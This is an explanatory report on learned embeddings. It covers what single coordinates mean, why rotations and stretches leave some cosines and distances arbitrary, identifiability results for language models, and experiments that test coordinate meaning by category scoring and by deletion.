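# What single embedding dimensions mean, and when distance or cosine similarity between embeddings is informative

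## What an embedding is and how two embeddings are compared

In machine learning, an embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, learned by a neural network, that represents something such as a word, a sentence, a photograph, or the point a language model has reached in a text. Networks compute only with numbers, so their inputs must first be converted to numbers. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a text embedding as a vector of *d* real numbers that a model produces from a text of any length, where *d* is the same for a three-word query as for a long article. Because the lists have the same length, a computer can compare any two. Search engines, recommendation systems and document clustering all rely on such comparisons.

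Representing meaning with a few numbers is an older idea than neural networks, and in its early forms a person could interpret each number. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to work from 1957 by Osgood and colleagues, who found that the emotional meaning of words varied along scales of pleasantness, intensity and degree of control. On these scales "heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. Another interpretable method gives each word a very long list of numbers, each of which counts how often one particular other word, such as "pie" or "computer", appears nearby. Learned embeddings are much shorter (50 to 1,000 numbers for a word) and work better in practice, but Jurafsky and Martin write that their numbers "don't have a clear interpretation".

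### Four kinds of embedding

The simplest kind of embedding gives every word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained such vectors to predict which words appear near a given word. These vectors are now best known as word2vec, the name of the software. During training, each word has two vectors, one for its role as the given word and one for its role as a neighbour. If "apricot" and "jam" occur close together in the training text, training adjusts the first vector of "apricot" and the second vector of "jam" to increase their dot product, a simple measure of agreement defined below. It then draws a few words at random, such as "Tolstoy", and adjusts the vectors to reduce the dot product of "apricot" with each of them. On large datasets, two to five random words per true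 pair are enough. After training, the user either adds each word's two vectors together or discards the second set.

Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the method works because such words also tend to have similar meanings. These vectors are called static because a word's vector doesn't change with context, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Static word vectors are still in use. GloVe is a well-known set fit to statistics on how often words occur together across a whole corpus, and in *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained it to cover newer words.

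A large language model uses tables of fixed vectors at its input and output, with one row per token. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in the input table. It uses the output table to score every possible next token. Many models use a single table for both jobs, which is called weight tying, while others keep two. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 1.16 billion parameters for the input and output tables together. Each row has 2,880 numbers, according to the list of models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), so each table must have roughly 200,000 rows.

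Between the two tables, the model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it, partly using information from earlier tokens. The vector at any stage is called a hidden state. Its length is the same at every layer, with 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (32 layers) and 8,192 in a 70-billion-parameter one (80 layers). Unlike a table row, a hidden state depends on context. "Mouse" after "the cat chased the" and "mouse" after "click the" start from the same row but end up with different hidden states. The chapter *Transformers*, from the same textbook by Jurafsky and Martin, explains that the vector mostly represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the next token near the top.

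The same objective shapes both the tables and the hidden states. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, about 0.7 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts all the weights, including the tables, to reduce the average loss. The objective doesn't directly reward close hidden states for texts that mean the same, so any such closeness is a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

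Search requires a single vector for a whole text. This report calls a model that produces one an encoder, though some authors use the word for any network that outputs a vector for every token. Most recent encoders start as language models, whose many hidden states must be reduced to one vector. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a Persian retrieval model, uses the final hidden state at the last token and omits the part of the model that scores next tokens. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), adapted from Google's Gemma 4 language model, instead runs a text through 24 layers with hidden states of 512 numbers and takes the mean over all positions. It then applies a learned linear map that yields 768 numbers and scales the result to length one.

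The usual training for encoders is contrastive: it pulls matched texts together and pushes others apart. A batch holds queries, each paired with a passage that answers it, and for any one query the passages belonging to the other queries serve as wrong answers. The loss is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the query to its own passage, the sum runs over all the passages, and τ, the temperature, sets how much a small lead counts. In *Yalda-Embedding* the similarity is the cosine and τ is 0.05. If the right passage has cosine 0.8 with the query and its only rival has 0.7, the lead of 0.1 becomes 2 after division by τ, the right passage gets 88% of the total weight, and the loss is 0.13. Should the two cosines be equal, the loss would be 0.69.

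Besides contrastive training, an encoder can be trained to copy the vectors of a larger one. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained their encoder almost entirely this way in its first stage, using Gemini Embedding 2 as the larger encoder. Gemini Embedding 2 places text, images, audio and video in one space and, according to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page, outputs between 128 and 3,072 numbers, as the user chooses.

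### Coordinates, directions and axes

A map with a town hall at its centre can illustrate the space that contains these vectors. A mill 3 km east and 4 km north of the town hall has the vector (3, 4), and a church 4 km east and 3 km north has the vector (4, 3). Each of these numbers is a coordinate. Much of the literature uses "dimension" to mean a coordinate, as do people who ask what "dimension 212" of an embedding means.

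The two axes, east and north, form the basis, which determines what the coordinates measure. A direction is any line through the centre, such as east or north-east. A building's position along the north-east line depends on both its coordinates. For the mill, this position is (3 + 4)/√2, or about 4.95 km, which neither coordinate gives on its own.

We can redraw the axes without moving the buildings. The first axis now runs from the town hall straight towards the mill, and the second is a quarter-turn to its left. The mill's coordinates become (5, 0) and the church's become (4.8, −1.4). All four numbers have changed, and one is now zero, but the mill and the church are each still 5 km from the hall. The distance between them and the angle between them as seen from the hall are also unchanged. A change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles is called a rotation. Here, the term also includes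 reflections, such as measuring west instead of east, which only flips the sign of one coordinate.

An embedding of 768 numbers has 768 axes at right angles to each other, and the arithmetic is the same as in two or three dimensions. How much a single coordinate can mean depends on whether training favored those axes over rotated ones.

### Dot product, distance and cosine

Nearly all practical comparisons of two vectors use one of three measures. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which for the mill and the church is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching coordinates, here √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its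 squared coordinates, which is 5 for both buildings, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Doubling the church's vector to (8, 6) doubles its length but keeps its direction. The dot product doubles and the distance nearly quadruples, but the cosine stays the same. The last row shows both original vectors divided by their lengths.

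| Pair of vectors | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 24 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (3, 4) and (8, 6) | 48 | 5.39 | 0.96 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

This can change the answer on real data. Jurafsky and Martin count how often three words appear near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information", which fits their meanings. But Euclidean distance puts "digital" closer to "cherry" (about 2,404) than to "information" (about 2,833). This is because "information" has larger counts and so a longer vector, and Euclidean distance reflects differences in length as well as in neighbouring words. The dot product has a related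 fault, since it favours long vectors, and with counts, frequent words tend to have long vectors. Cosine divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, which removes this effect, and that is the main reason it became the standard choice.

Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, which may carry useful information or may only reflect word frequency. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, warns of a similar loss in medical data, where a weak and a strong response to a treatment may show the same relative pattern, so scaling both to length one erases the difference a doctor cares about.

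For vectors that already have length one, much of the choice disappears. Expanding the square of the distance between any two vectors a and b gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b

where ‖a‖ is the length of a and a·b is the dot product. If both lengths are 1, the dot product is the cosine, and the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2cos. The last row of the table bears this out: 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08, and the square root of 0.08 is 0.28. As the cosine falls from 1 to −1, the squared distance climbs steadily from 0 to 4, so the pair with the highest cosine is always the pair with the smallest distance, and the two measures put any collection of pairs in the same order.

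When vectors differ in length, distance and cosine similarity can rank them differently. For example, the well at (0, 1) is closer to the mill at (3, 4) than the doubled church at (8, 6) is by distance (4.24 against 5.39), but the church is closer by cosine similarity (0.96 against 0.80). If all three vectors are scaled to length one, the squared distances to the mill become 0.08 for the church and 0.40 for the well, so the church is closer by both measures. Schechter Vera and colleagues build this scaling into their encoder, so users of EmbeddingGemma 2 get the same ranking from dot product, distance or cosine similarity. Someone comparing raw hidden states or rows of a token table has to choose between these measures, because the rankings can differ.

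### What a reader of embeddings wants to know

Anyone using embeddings needs to be able to answer two questions, one of which is what a single coordinate means, if it means anything. In a vector of neighbour counts, a coordinate has a known meaning because somebody decided in advance which word it would count, such as "pie". Nobody assigns meanings to the coordinates of a learned embedding. If an encoder turns a paragraph into 768 numbers and the 212th is unusually large, that coordinate may track some property of texts, a small part of many properties, or nothing a person would recognise.

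The other question is what a relation between two vectors means. Suppose two paragraphs have a cosine of 0.83. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that such a score may reflect similar meaning, looser relatedness, paraphrase, relevance to a query, or just overlap in wording, and the number alone isn't enough to determine which. For example, "coffee" and "cup" are closely related but have very different meanings. Whether 0.83 is high also depends on what unrelated paragraphs score in the same model.

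Rotating a whole set of embeddings changes their coordinates but not the dot products, distances or cosines between them. So the distances and similarities between embeddings may be very informative even when no single coordinate means anything.

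## Working out what the training objective leaves arbitrary

The first step in interpreting a set of embeddings is to look for changes to them that would leave all the model's outputs unchanged. A training loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for the original and changed embeddings. If such a change alters a coordinate, a cosine or a distance, the loss did not determine that quantity. Its value came from something else, such as the random initialisation or the optimiser's path from there.

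### Rotating and stretching a small recommender

Take a recommender system that predicts how much each user will like each item. It gives every user and every item a vector, and the predicted score is the dot product of the two. Suppose items A and B have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users, Ann and Ben, have (3, 1) and (3, −1). Ann's predicted scores for A and B are then 4 and 2, and Ben's are 2 and 4. Every row of this table gives the same four scores:

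| Change | Items A and B | Ann and Ben | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0 |
| Rotate everything by 45° | (1.41, 0), (0, −1.41) | (2.83, −1.41), (1.41, −2.83) | 0 |
| Double the items' first coordinate, halve the users' | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1) | 0.6 |
| Double the items' second coordinate, halve the users' | (1, 2), (1, −2) | (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5) | −0.6 |

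Unlike the rotation, the stretches change the cosine, and they can give it any value strictly between −1 and 1. Stretching the items' first axis by a factor *s* gives a cosine of (*s*² − 1)/(*s*² + 1), which is 0.98 for *s* = 10 and −0.98 for *s* = 0.1. If the loss depends only on the scores, the data can't determine whether A and B are alike, unrelated or opposed.

More generally, let M be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiplying every item vector by M and every user vector by the inverse of M's transpose leaves all the user–item dot products unchanged. Any such M is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, so the table already includes the operations that make it up.

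Word vectors have the same freedom. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the objectives of word2vec and GloVe contain the word vectors and the context vectors only through their products. Any invertible matrix M therefore turns one best solution into another, but only rotations and a common scaling of all vectors preserve the cosines. For vectors of 300 numbers, M has 90,000 entries. Rotations account for 44,850 degrees of freedom and common scaling for one, which leaves 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the fit. Carrington and colleagues conclude that when one set of word vectors scores higher than another on a similarity test, part of the difference may come from which of the equally good solutions each training run reached.

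A difference in rotation alone can make vectors from separate training runs incomparable. *Word Embeddings* (2020) explains that random starting values give each run its own orientation, so the cosine between a word's vectors from two runs has no useful meaning until someone aligns the two spaces.

### How a penalty can fix the stretch

Most training adds a penalty on large numbers to the loss, and the form of the penalty decides whether the stretches remain free. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, compared two common forms. Their data is a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model has two matrices, A and B, each with one row of *k* numbers per item. The rows of B are the item embeddings, and a user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items that user has consumed, or XA for all users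 at once. The predictions are XABᵀ, and training makes them resemble X while keeping one of these totals small:

- product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Under the product penalty, the objective depends on A and B only through ABᵀ. If D is a diagonal matrix that rescales each axis by its own nonzero factor, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the objective and the predictions unchanged. The cosines can still change. Because these models are linear, Steck and colleagues could derive the solutions exactly and compare different choices of D. When there are as many coordinates as items, one choice makes the item vectors orthogonal, so any two different items have cosine 0. Another makes the cosines between users equal to those between the raw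 rows of X, so the model adds nothing to the comparison of users.

The separate penalties remove this freedom, because stretching an axis now changes the total penalty. In the example, the squared lengths of the four vectors add up to 24 at the start and to 16.5 after the items' first axis doubles. The smallest total that gives the same scores is 16, reached when the items' first axis is stretched by √3, and the items' cosine is then 0.5. Rotations are still free because they don't change lengths, but the cosine now has a single value. That value comes from balancing the spread of the users against the spread of the items, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the best measure of similarity.

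They also simulated data with known clusters. They assigned 1,000 items to five clusters, gave 20,000 users preferences among the clusters, and fitted embeddings of 50 numbers. Items in the same cluster should have come out similar. Three moderate choices of D under the product penalty gave three very different patterns of item–item cosines, and the separate penalties gave a fourth. They compared the patterns by eye and did not score how well each recovered the clusters, so the results show that the cosines vary but give little evidence about which choice is best. They conjecture that deep networks have the same problem or a worse one.

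One of their remedies is to compare predictions instead of embeddings. In every row of the table above, Ann's predicted scores are (4, 2) and Ben's are (2, 4), so the cosine between their scores is always 0.8. The cosine between their embeddings is 0.8 at first, but it becomes 0.38 and 0.95 after the two stretches.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tests how much the similarities between embeddings can change while a network's predictions stay the same. Cain applied an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer of a small photograph classifier and put the inverse into the weights that follow, which left the predictions unchanged. When the matrix's largest stretch was 20 times its smallest, cosines changed by only 0.08 on average, but about 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour. Cain chose these matrices, so the figures show how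 much similarities can change, not how much they differ between two ordinary training runs.

### Unit length during training and afterwards

In a reply to Steck and colleagues, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the problem comes from the training rather than from cosine similarity. According to the paper, if training holds every item vector to length one, stretching the vectors would break that constraint, so the training no longer leaves the stretch arbitrary.

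Scaling vectors to length one after training does not help, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths. The stretched items (2, 1) and (2, −1) become (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45), and their cosine is still 0.6. The version with cosine −0.6 also keeps its value. Bouhsine agrees that the unit-length constraint has to apply during training.

Constraining items to length one during training does help, but the paper's proof that any stretch must push at least one item off length one is wrong, because a gain on one axis can cancel a loss on another. Scaling the example's items to length one gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 then gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both items still have length one, and the users can be rescaled to compensate as before, but the cosine has gone from 0 to 0.5.

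A third item at (1, 0) would rule this out, since its length would grow to 1.22. Each item of fixed length adds one equation that M must satisfy. With *k* coordinates, excluding every stretch along the axes takes at least *k* suitably varied items, and excluding everything except rotations takes at least *k*(*k* + 1)/2. For 768 coordinates, the second number is 295,296. If a recommender has fewer items than that and no constraint or penalty on its user vectors, its cosines remain partly arbitrary.

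Cosine similarity is less arbitrary for contrastive encoders. Their loss often uses the cosine itself as the score, as in Yalda-Embedding. When one network produces both the query and passage vectors, any matrix applied to the queries also applies to the passages, so the query vectors can't compensate for a stretch of the passage vectors the way separate user vectors could. Given enough varied texts, only rotations and a common scaling preserve all the scores. If the vectors are scaled to length one inside the loss, however, the lengths of the raw vectors remain arbitrary. Raw dot products and distances are then arbitrary too, so anyone comparing the vectors should first scale them to length one.

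### What next-token probabilities determine

A language model scores tokens the way the recommender scores items. The final hidden state takes the place of the user, each row of the output table that of an item, and their dot product is the token's score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. With hidden state (3, 1) and output rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), the logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Multiplying the rows by any nonzero factor and dividing the hidden state by the same factor leaves the logits and probabilities unchanged.

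Could two models give the same probabilities and differ in some more drastic way? Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give the conditions under which they can't. Suppose two models have the same vocabulary and the same width, and assign the same probability to every token after every text. Suppose also that one of them meets a diversity condition, which has two parts:

- its final hidden states, taken over all texts, span the whole space, so no direction goes unused;
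- the differences between its output rows and one chosen row also span the whole space.

Then a single invertible matrix M maps the hidden states of one model to those of the other, and the inverse of M's transpose maps the differences between its output rows to the corresponding differences in the other model. The theorem concerns differences because adding the same vector to every output row shifts all logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

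Removing the third token from the example shows why diversity matters. The two remaining rows differ only by (0, 2), which lies along the second axis. The hidden states (3, 1) and (50, 1) now give identical probabilities, so the first coordinate could hold anything, including a nonlinear function of the text. For models like this, Marconato and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the matrix relates only the parts of the vectors that contribute to the logits. A space of *d* coordinates needs at least *d* + 1 tokens to meet the diversity condition. Language models have enough tokens, since they have tens of thousands or more and at most some thousands of coordinates. Confirming that the vectors span the space still requires checking them.

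Equivalent models share the properties that invertible matrices preserve. These matrices keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, so if the output row of "easy" minus that of "easiest" is parallel to "lucky" minus "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in all of them. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is then always the same multiple of the logarithm of the ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest". If a weighted sum of coordinates separates English texts from others in one model, some weighted sum does so in every equivalent model, possibly with different weights. Likewise, if appending a question to a text changes the final hidden state by a fixed linear rule in one model, it does so by some fixed linear rule in all of them. Such properties hold in all equivalent models or in none, which explains the paper's title. A stretch can change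 angles, lengths and the direction of greatest variance, so equivalent models need not share these.

### Why normalisation may allow only rotations

The theorem treats the hidden state as the output of a function with no internal structure. In a real transformer, the layers constrain the hidden state, especially through normalisation. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates (its length, up to a constant factor) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor called a gain.

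Stretches interfere with this division because they can change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. The hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have length 3.16, so the normalisation divides them by the same number. Halving the first coordinate gives (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 3), with lengths 1.80 and 3.04, so the normalisation now divides them by different numbers. The next layer's weights could compensate for a common factor, but not for one that varies from text to text. A rotation leaves all lengths unchanged, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating, as *La RoSA* (2025) sets out.

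A whole model can therefore be rotated in three steps:

1. Move the gains into the weights that read the normalised vectors, because gains act on particular axes.
2. Rotate everything that writes to the hidden state, which means the input table and the output weights of every layer.
3. Apply the reverse rotation in everything that reads from it, including the output table.

*ARO* (2026) stresses that all layers must share one rotation, since each layer adds its result to the same running vector. The nonlinear steps inside a layer don't interfere, because the rotation is reversed before them. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate language models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers. LayerNorm, an older normalisation than RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how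 to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights, after which any rotation works.

Together with the theorem, this limits how much the final hidden states can differ between two models with equal outputs. If the vectors are taken from RMSNorm before the gains are applied, they all have the same length. M must then preserve the length of every one of these vectors, and with enough varied texts only rotations do that, so the cosines between the vectors are the same in both models.

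How arbitrary a cosine is depends heavily on where in the model the vectors are read. In a model with separate input and output tables, doubling one of the final gains and halving the matching column of the output table changes no logit. Cosines between final vectors taken after the gains can therefore change while the model's outputs stay the same, as with the items in the recommender. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a similar case inside attention, the mechanism by which a position in the text draws on earlier ones. Attention takes the dot product of a "query" vector with "key" vectors, and in its basic form, applying any invertible matrix to the keys and the matching inverse to the queries leaves the result unchanged. One published method saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with each other. The paper points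 out that two versions of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens under this rule.

### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent embeddings. That depends on how one measures closeness. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one model's probabilities when the other's are the true ones. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their embeddings.

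One construction starts with a model whose output rows all have the same length, and whose hidden states are each closest in direction to the row of the correct label. A second model swaps the labels' positions, so that neighbouring labels end up far apart, and moves the hidden states along with them. Lengthening the rows makes both models give nearly all the probability to the same label, so the other labels, on which they disagree, add little to the KL divergence between them. When the row length went from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A score of linear relatedness between the two models, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

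The same paper reports two trained image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a relatedness of only 0.55. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. This is weaker evidence than the construction because the classifiers' outputs were not close (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1) and the embeddings had only two coordinates, which leaves little room for ten classes. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar embeddings.

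Close logits are a better guarantee of similar embeddings than a small KL divergence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' logits are close, after centring them to average zero for each input, then one model's embeddings are approximately a linear transformation of the other's. How good the approximation is depends on how much the logits vary in the direction where they vary least. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no probability is ever tiny, and the bound gets weaker as the smallest probability shrinks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 1/50,000, and even at that value the bound allows the squared logit distance to be 23 million times the KL divergence.

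When a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher", the training objective affects what can be read from the student's embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher on images of birds so that a linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from its embeddings with 92% accuracy. Students that minimised KL divergence identified the bird classes as well as the teacher did, but the attributes could be read from their embeddings with only 6% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. For students that matched the logits, accuracy on the attributes was 72% to 75%. Nielsen and colleagues tested image models and left language models to future work.

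### What survives each change

A quantity that the loss does not determine still has a definite value in a trained model, and that value may be useful. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that cosine similarity often tracks meaning in language models, although the pre-training objective does not determine it. The paper attributes this to gradient descent, which tends to produce spaces where ordinary angles are informative. It adds that in Llama models cosine similarity behaves much like the causal inner product, a measure designed to reflect separate concepts. Coordinates may also be less arbitrary than the loss implies, since the common optimiser Adam treats each axis separately. These effects come from particular training methods. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who reports such a quantity as more than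 a feature of one trained model should show that it stays the same across random seeds and training runs.

The table below covers comparisons between two vectors of the same kind, such as two items or two hidden states. "Order kept" means the values change but their ranking doesn't.

| Change | Coordinates | Cosines | Distances | Dot products | Where the outputs allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
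| Rotation | Change | Survive | Survive | Survive | Recommenders with either penalty; word2vec and GloVe; contrastive encoders; language models with RMSNorm, once the gains are in the next weights |
| One factor for all vectors | Change | Survive | Order kept | Order kept | Recommenders with the product penalty; word2vec and GloVe; hidden states before RMSNorm, which cancels the factor |
| A different factor for each axis | Change | Change | Change | Change | Recommenders with the product penalty; word2vec and GloVe; final hidden states after the gains, if the input and output tables are separate |
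| Any invertible matrix | Change | Change | Change | Change | Recommenders with the product penalty; word2vec and GloVe; queries and keys in basic attention; next-token predictors with no normalisation |
| A different factor for each vector | Change | Survive | Change | Change | Raw vectors from encoders whose loss uses only cosines |
| One vector added to all | Change | Change | Survive | Change | Rows of a language model's output table |
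| Any distortion of the parts that never affect a logit | Change | Change | Change | Change | Next-token predictors that fail the diversity condition |

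## Testing whether a single coordinate carries meaning

A loss that stays the same when the embeddings are rotated can't give any single coordinate a meaning, but the optimiser or the architecture may still favour the coordinate axes. Only an experiment on a given model can settle whether one of its coordinates tracks anything. The usual tests range from reading the words that score highest on a coordinate to deleting coordinates and measuring how much performance drops. Every test needs a control, in which it is repeated on randomly rotated embeddings.

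### Reading the words at the extremes

The easiest test is to embed a large collection of items, sort them by one coordinate, and read the twenty with the highest values and the twenty with the lowest. If the top twenty are all words for musical instruments, "musical instrument" is a candidate meaning for that coordinate.

A value is high only relative to the coordinate's usual range. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained GloVe vectors of 300 numbers on English Wikipedia and kept the 50,000 most frequent words. Words for jobs average 0.38 on coordinate 221 and 0.44 on coordinate 57. The average over all words is 0.37 on coordinate 221 and −0.05 on coordinate 57, so only coordinate 57 separates jobs from other words. On coordinate 133, car words average −0.08, close to the general average of −0.04, but their standard deviation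 is 0.15, against 0.35 for the whole vocabulary. A list of the highest and lowest words would miss this pattern because the car words are grouped in the middle of the ranking.

A worse problem is that the words at the extremes of almost any axis seem to share a theme, at least to a reader hoping to find one. Words with similar vectors have similar values on every axis, so when "violin" ranks near the top, "cello" usually does too. Finding them together reflects how close they are in the whole space and is weak evidence that the axis itself has a meaning.

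Chang and colleagues introduced the word intrusion test in 2009 for topic models. To test an embedding coordinate, the experimenter takes the five words with the highest values on it and adds an intruder, a word that ranks low on this coordinate but high on some other. People then see a list such as "flute, violin, mortgage, cello, trumpet, piano" and try to pick the intruder. Random guessing succeeds one time in six, so a coordinate passes if people do much better than that.

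Şenel and colleagues object that the test needs human judges for every coordinate and gives only a pass or a fail, although readability is a matter of degree. It also covers only five words out of 50,000. The problem of neighbours remains, because five close neighbours at the top of an arbitrary axis would make the intruder just as easy to spot.

### Scoring coordinates against known categories

To replace the judges, Şenel and colleagues compiled a dataset of 6,559 words in 110 categories, such as sciences, cooking and metals, with 91 words in an average category. For a category of *n* words, they take the λ*n* words with the highest values on a coordinate and compute

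score = 100 × (category words among those λ*n*) / *n*

They do the same at the bottom of the ranking and keep the higher score. A coordinate's score is its highest across all 110 categories, and an embedding's score is the average over its coordinates. They prefer λ = 5, so for a category of 91 words they look at the top 455 words out of 50,000. If 11 of the 91 are among them, the score is 12%.

| Vectors | Average score |
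|---|---|
| Random numbers | 5.1% |
| GloVe | 12.0% |
| Axes built from the averages of the category words | 51.5% |
| Axes built by weighting coordinates by how well they separate each category | 71.3% |

By chance, less than 1% of a category would fall in the top 455. Random vectors reach 5.1% because there are 220 chances for each coordinate to match, one at each end for each category. GloVe scores slightly higher than random vectors and far lower than the axes built from categories. Those axes show how high the score is when a coordinate does match a category, but comparing GloVe with them isn't fair because they were built from the same categories that the score counts.

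The average hides differences between coordinates. Coordinate 2 mostly picks out the sciences. Coordinate 45 picks out housing, rooms and the sciences. Coordinate 6 has only weak links, spread across many categories.

A category score can only detect meanings that are on the list of categories. A coordinate that tracked formality or word frequency would score badly, and GloVe's score rises from 8.4% with 30 categories to 12.0% with 110. GloVe's higher score than random vectors also doesn't show that its individual coordinates carry meaning. Random vectors have no clusters of related words, so GloVe would score higher on any set of axes, including arbitrary ones.

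### Deleting coordinates

Researchers can test whether a task depends on a coordinate by deleting it from every embedding and running the task again. They then compare the drop in performance with the drop from deleting other coordinates chosen at random.

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, removed half of the coordinates from six text encoders and measured performance on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. The table gives the average loss over ten random draws, relative to the full embedding. (For E5-Mistral they used a smaller version of the retrieval datasets.)

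| Encoder | Coordinates | Loss in retrieval | Loss in classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Contriever | 768 | 12.7% | 4.6% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 4.1% | 2.2% |

Takeshita and colleagues also deleted coordinates one at a time. No single deletion changed E5-large's average classification score of about 0.714 by more than a few ten-thousandths. The score fell for 594 of the 1,024 deletions and rose for the other 430. They call those 430 coordinates "degrading dimensions" and suggest that random deletion does little harm because it removes helpful and harmful coordinates together. They may be right, but effects this small would also split into rises and falls if information were spread thinly across all coordinates and the differences between them were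 noise. The overlap between datasets doesn't rule out this second explanation. No coordinate was harmful on all 13 retrieval datasets in this test, and a little over 20% of MPNet's were harmful on five of them. If every coordinate had an independent 40% chance of looking harmful on each dataset, 22% would look harmful on exactly five.

Removing more coordinates hurts some tasks sooner than others. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only the leading coordinates of each embedding, and got similar results with a random selection. With two of its 3,584 coordinates, the encoder gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 in classification, slightly more than the smaller E5-large with all 1,024 (75.7). In clustering, gte-Qwen2 lost 0.8 points when cut to 128 coordinates, while E5-large lost about 13. Scores for retrieval and sentence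 similarity fell sooner in every model, though gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points in retrieval at 512 coordinates.

Two coordinates out of 3,584 can be enough to classify reviews, and the uneven spread of the embeddings may explain why. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured this spread on a scale where 1 means equal in all directions. gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005 with a classification prompt and 0.078 with a prompt for search queries, so in classification most of the variation lies along very few directions. If those directions have components along nearly all the axes, almost any coordinate captures some of that variation.

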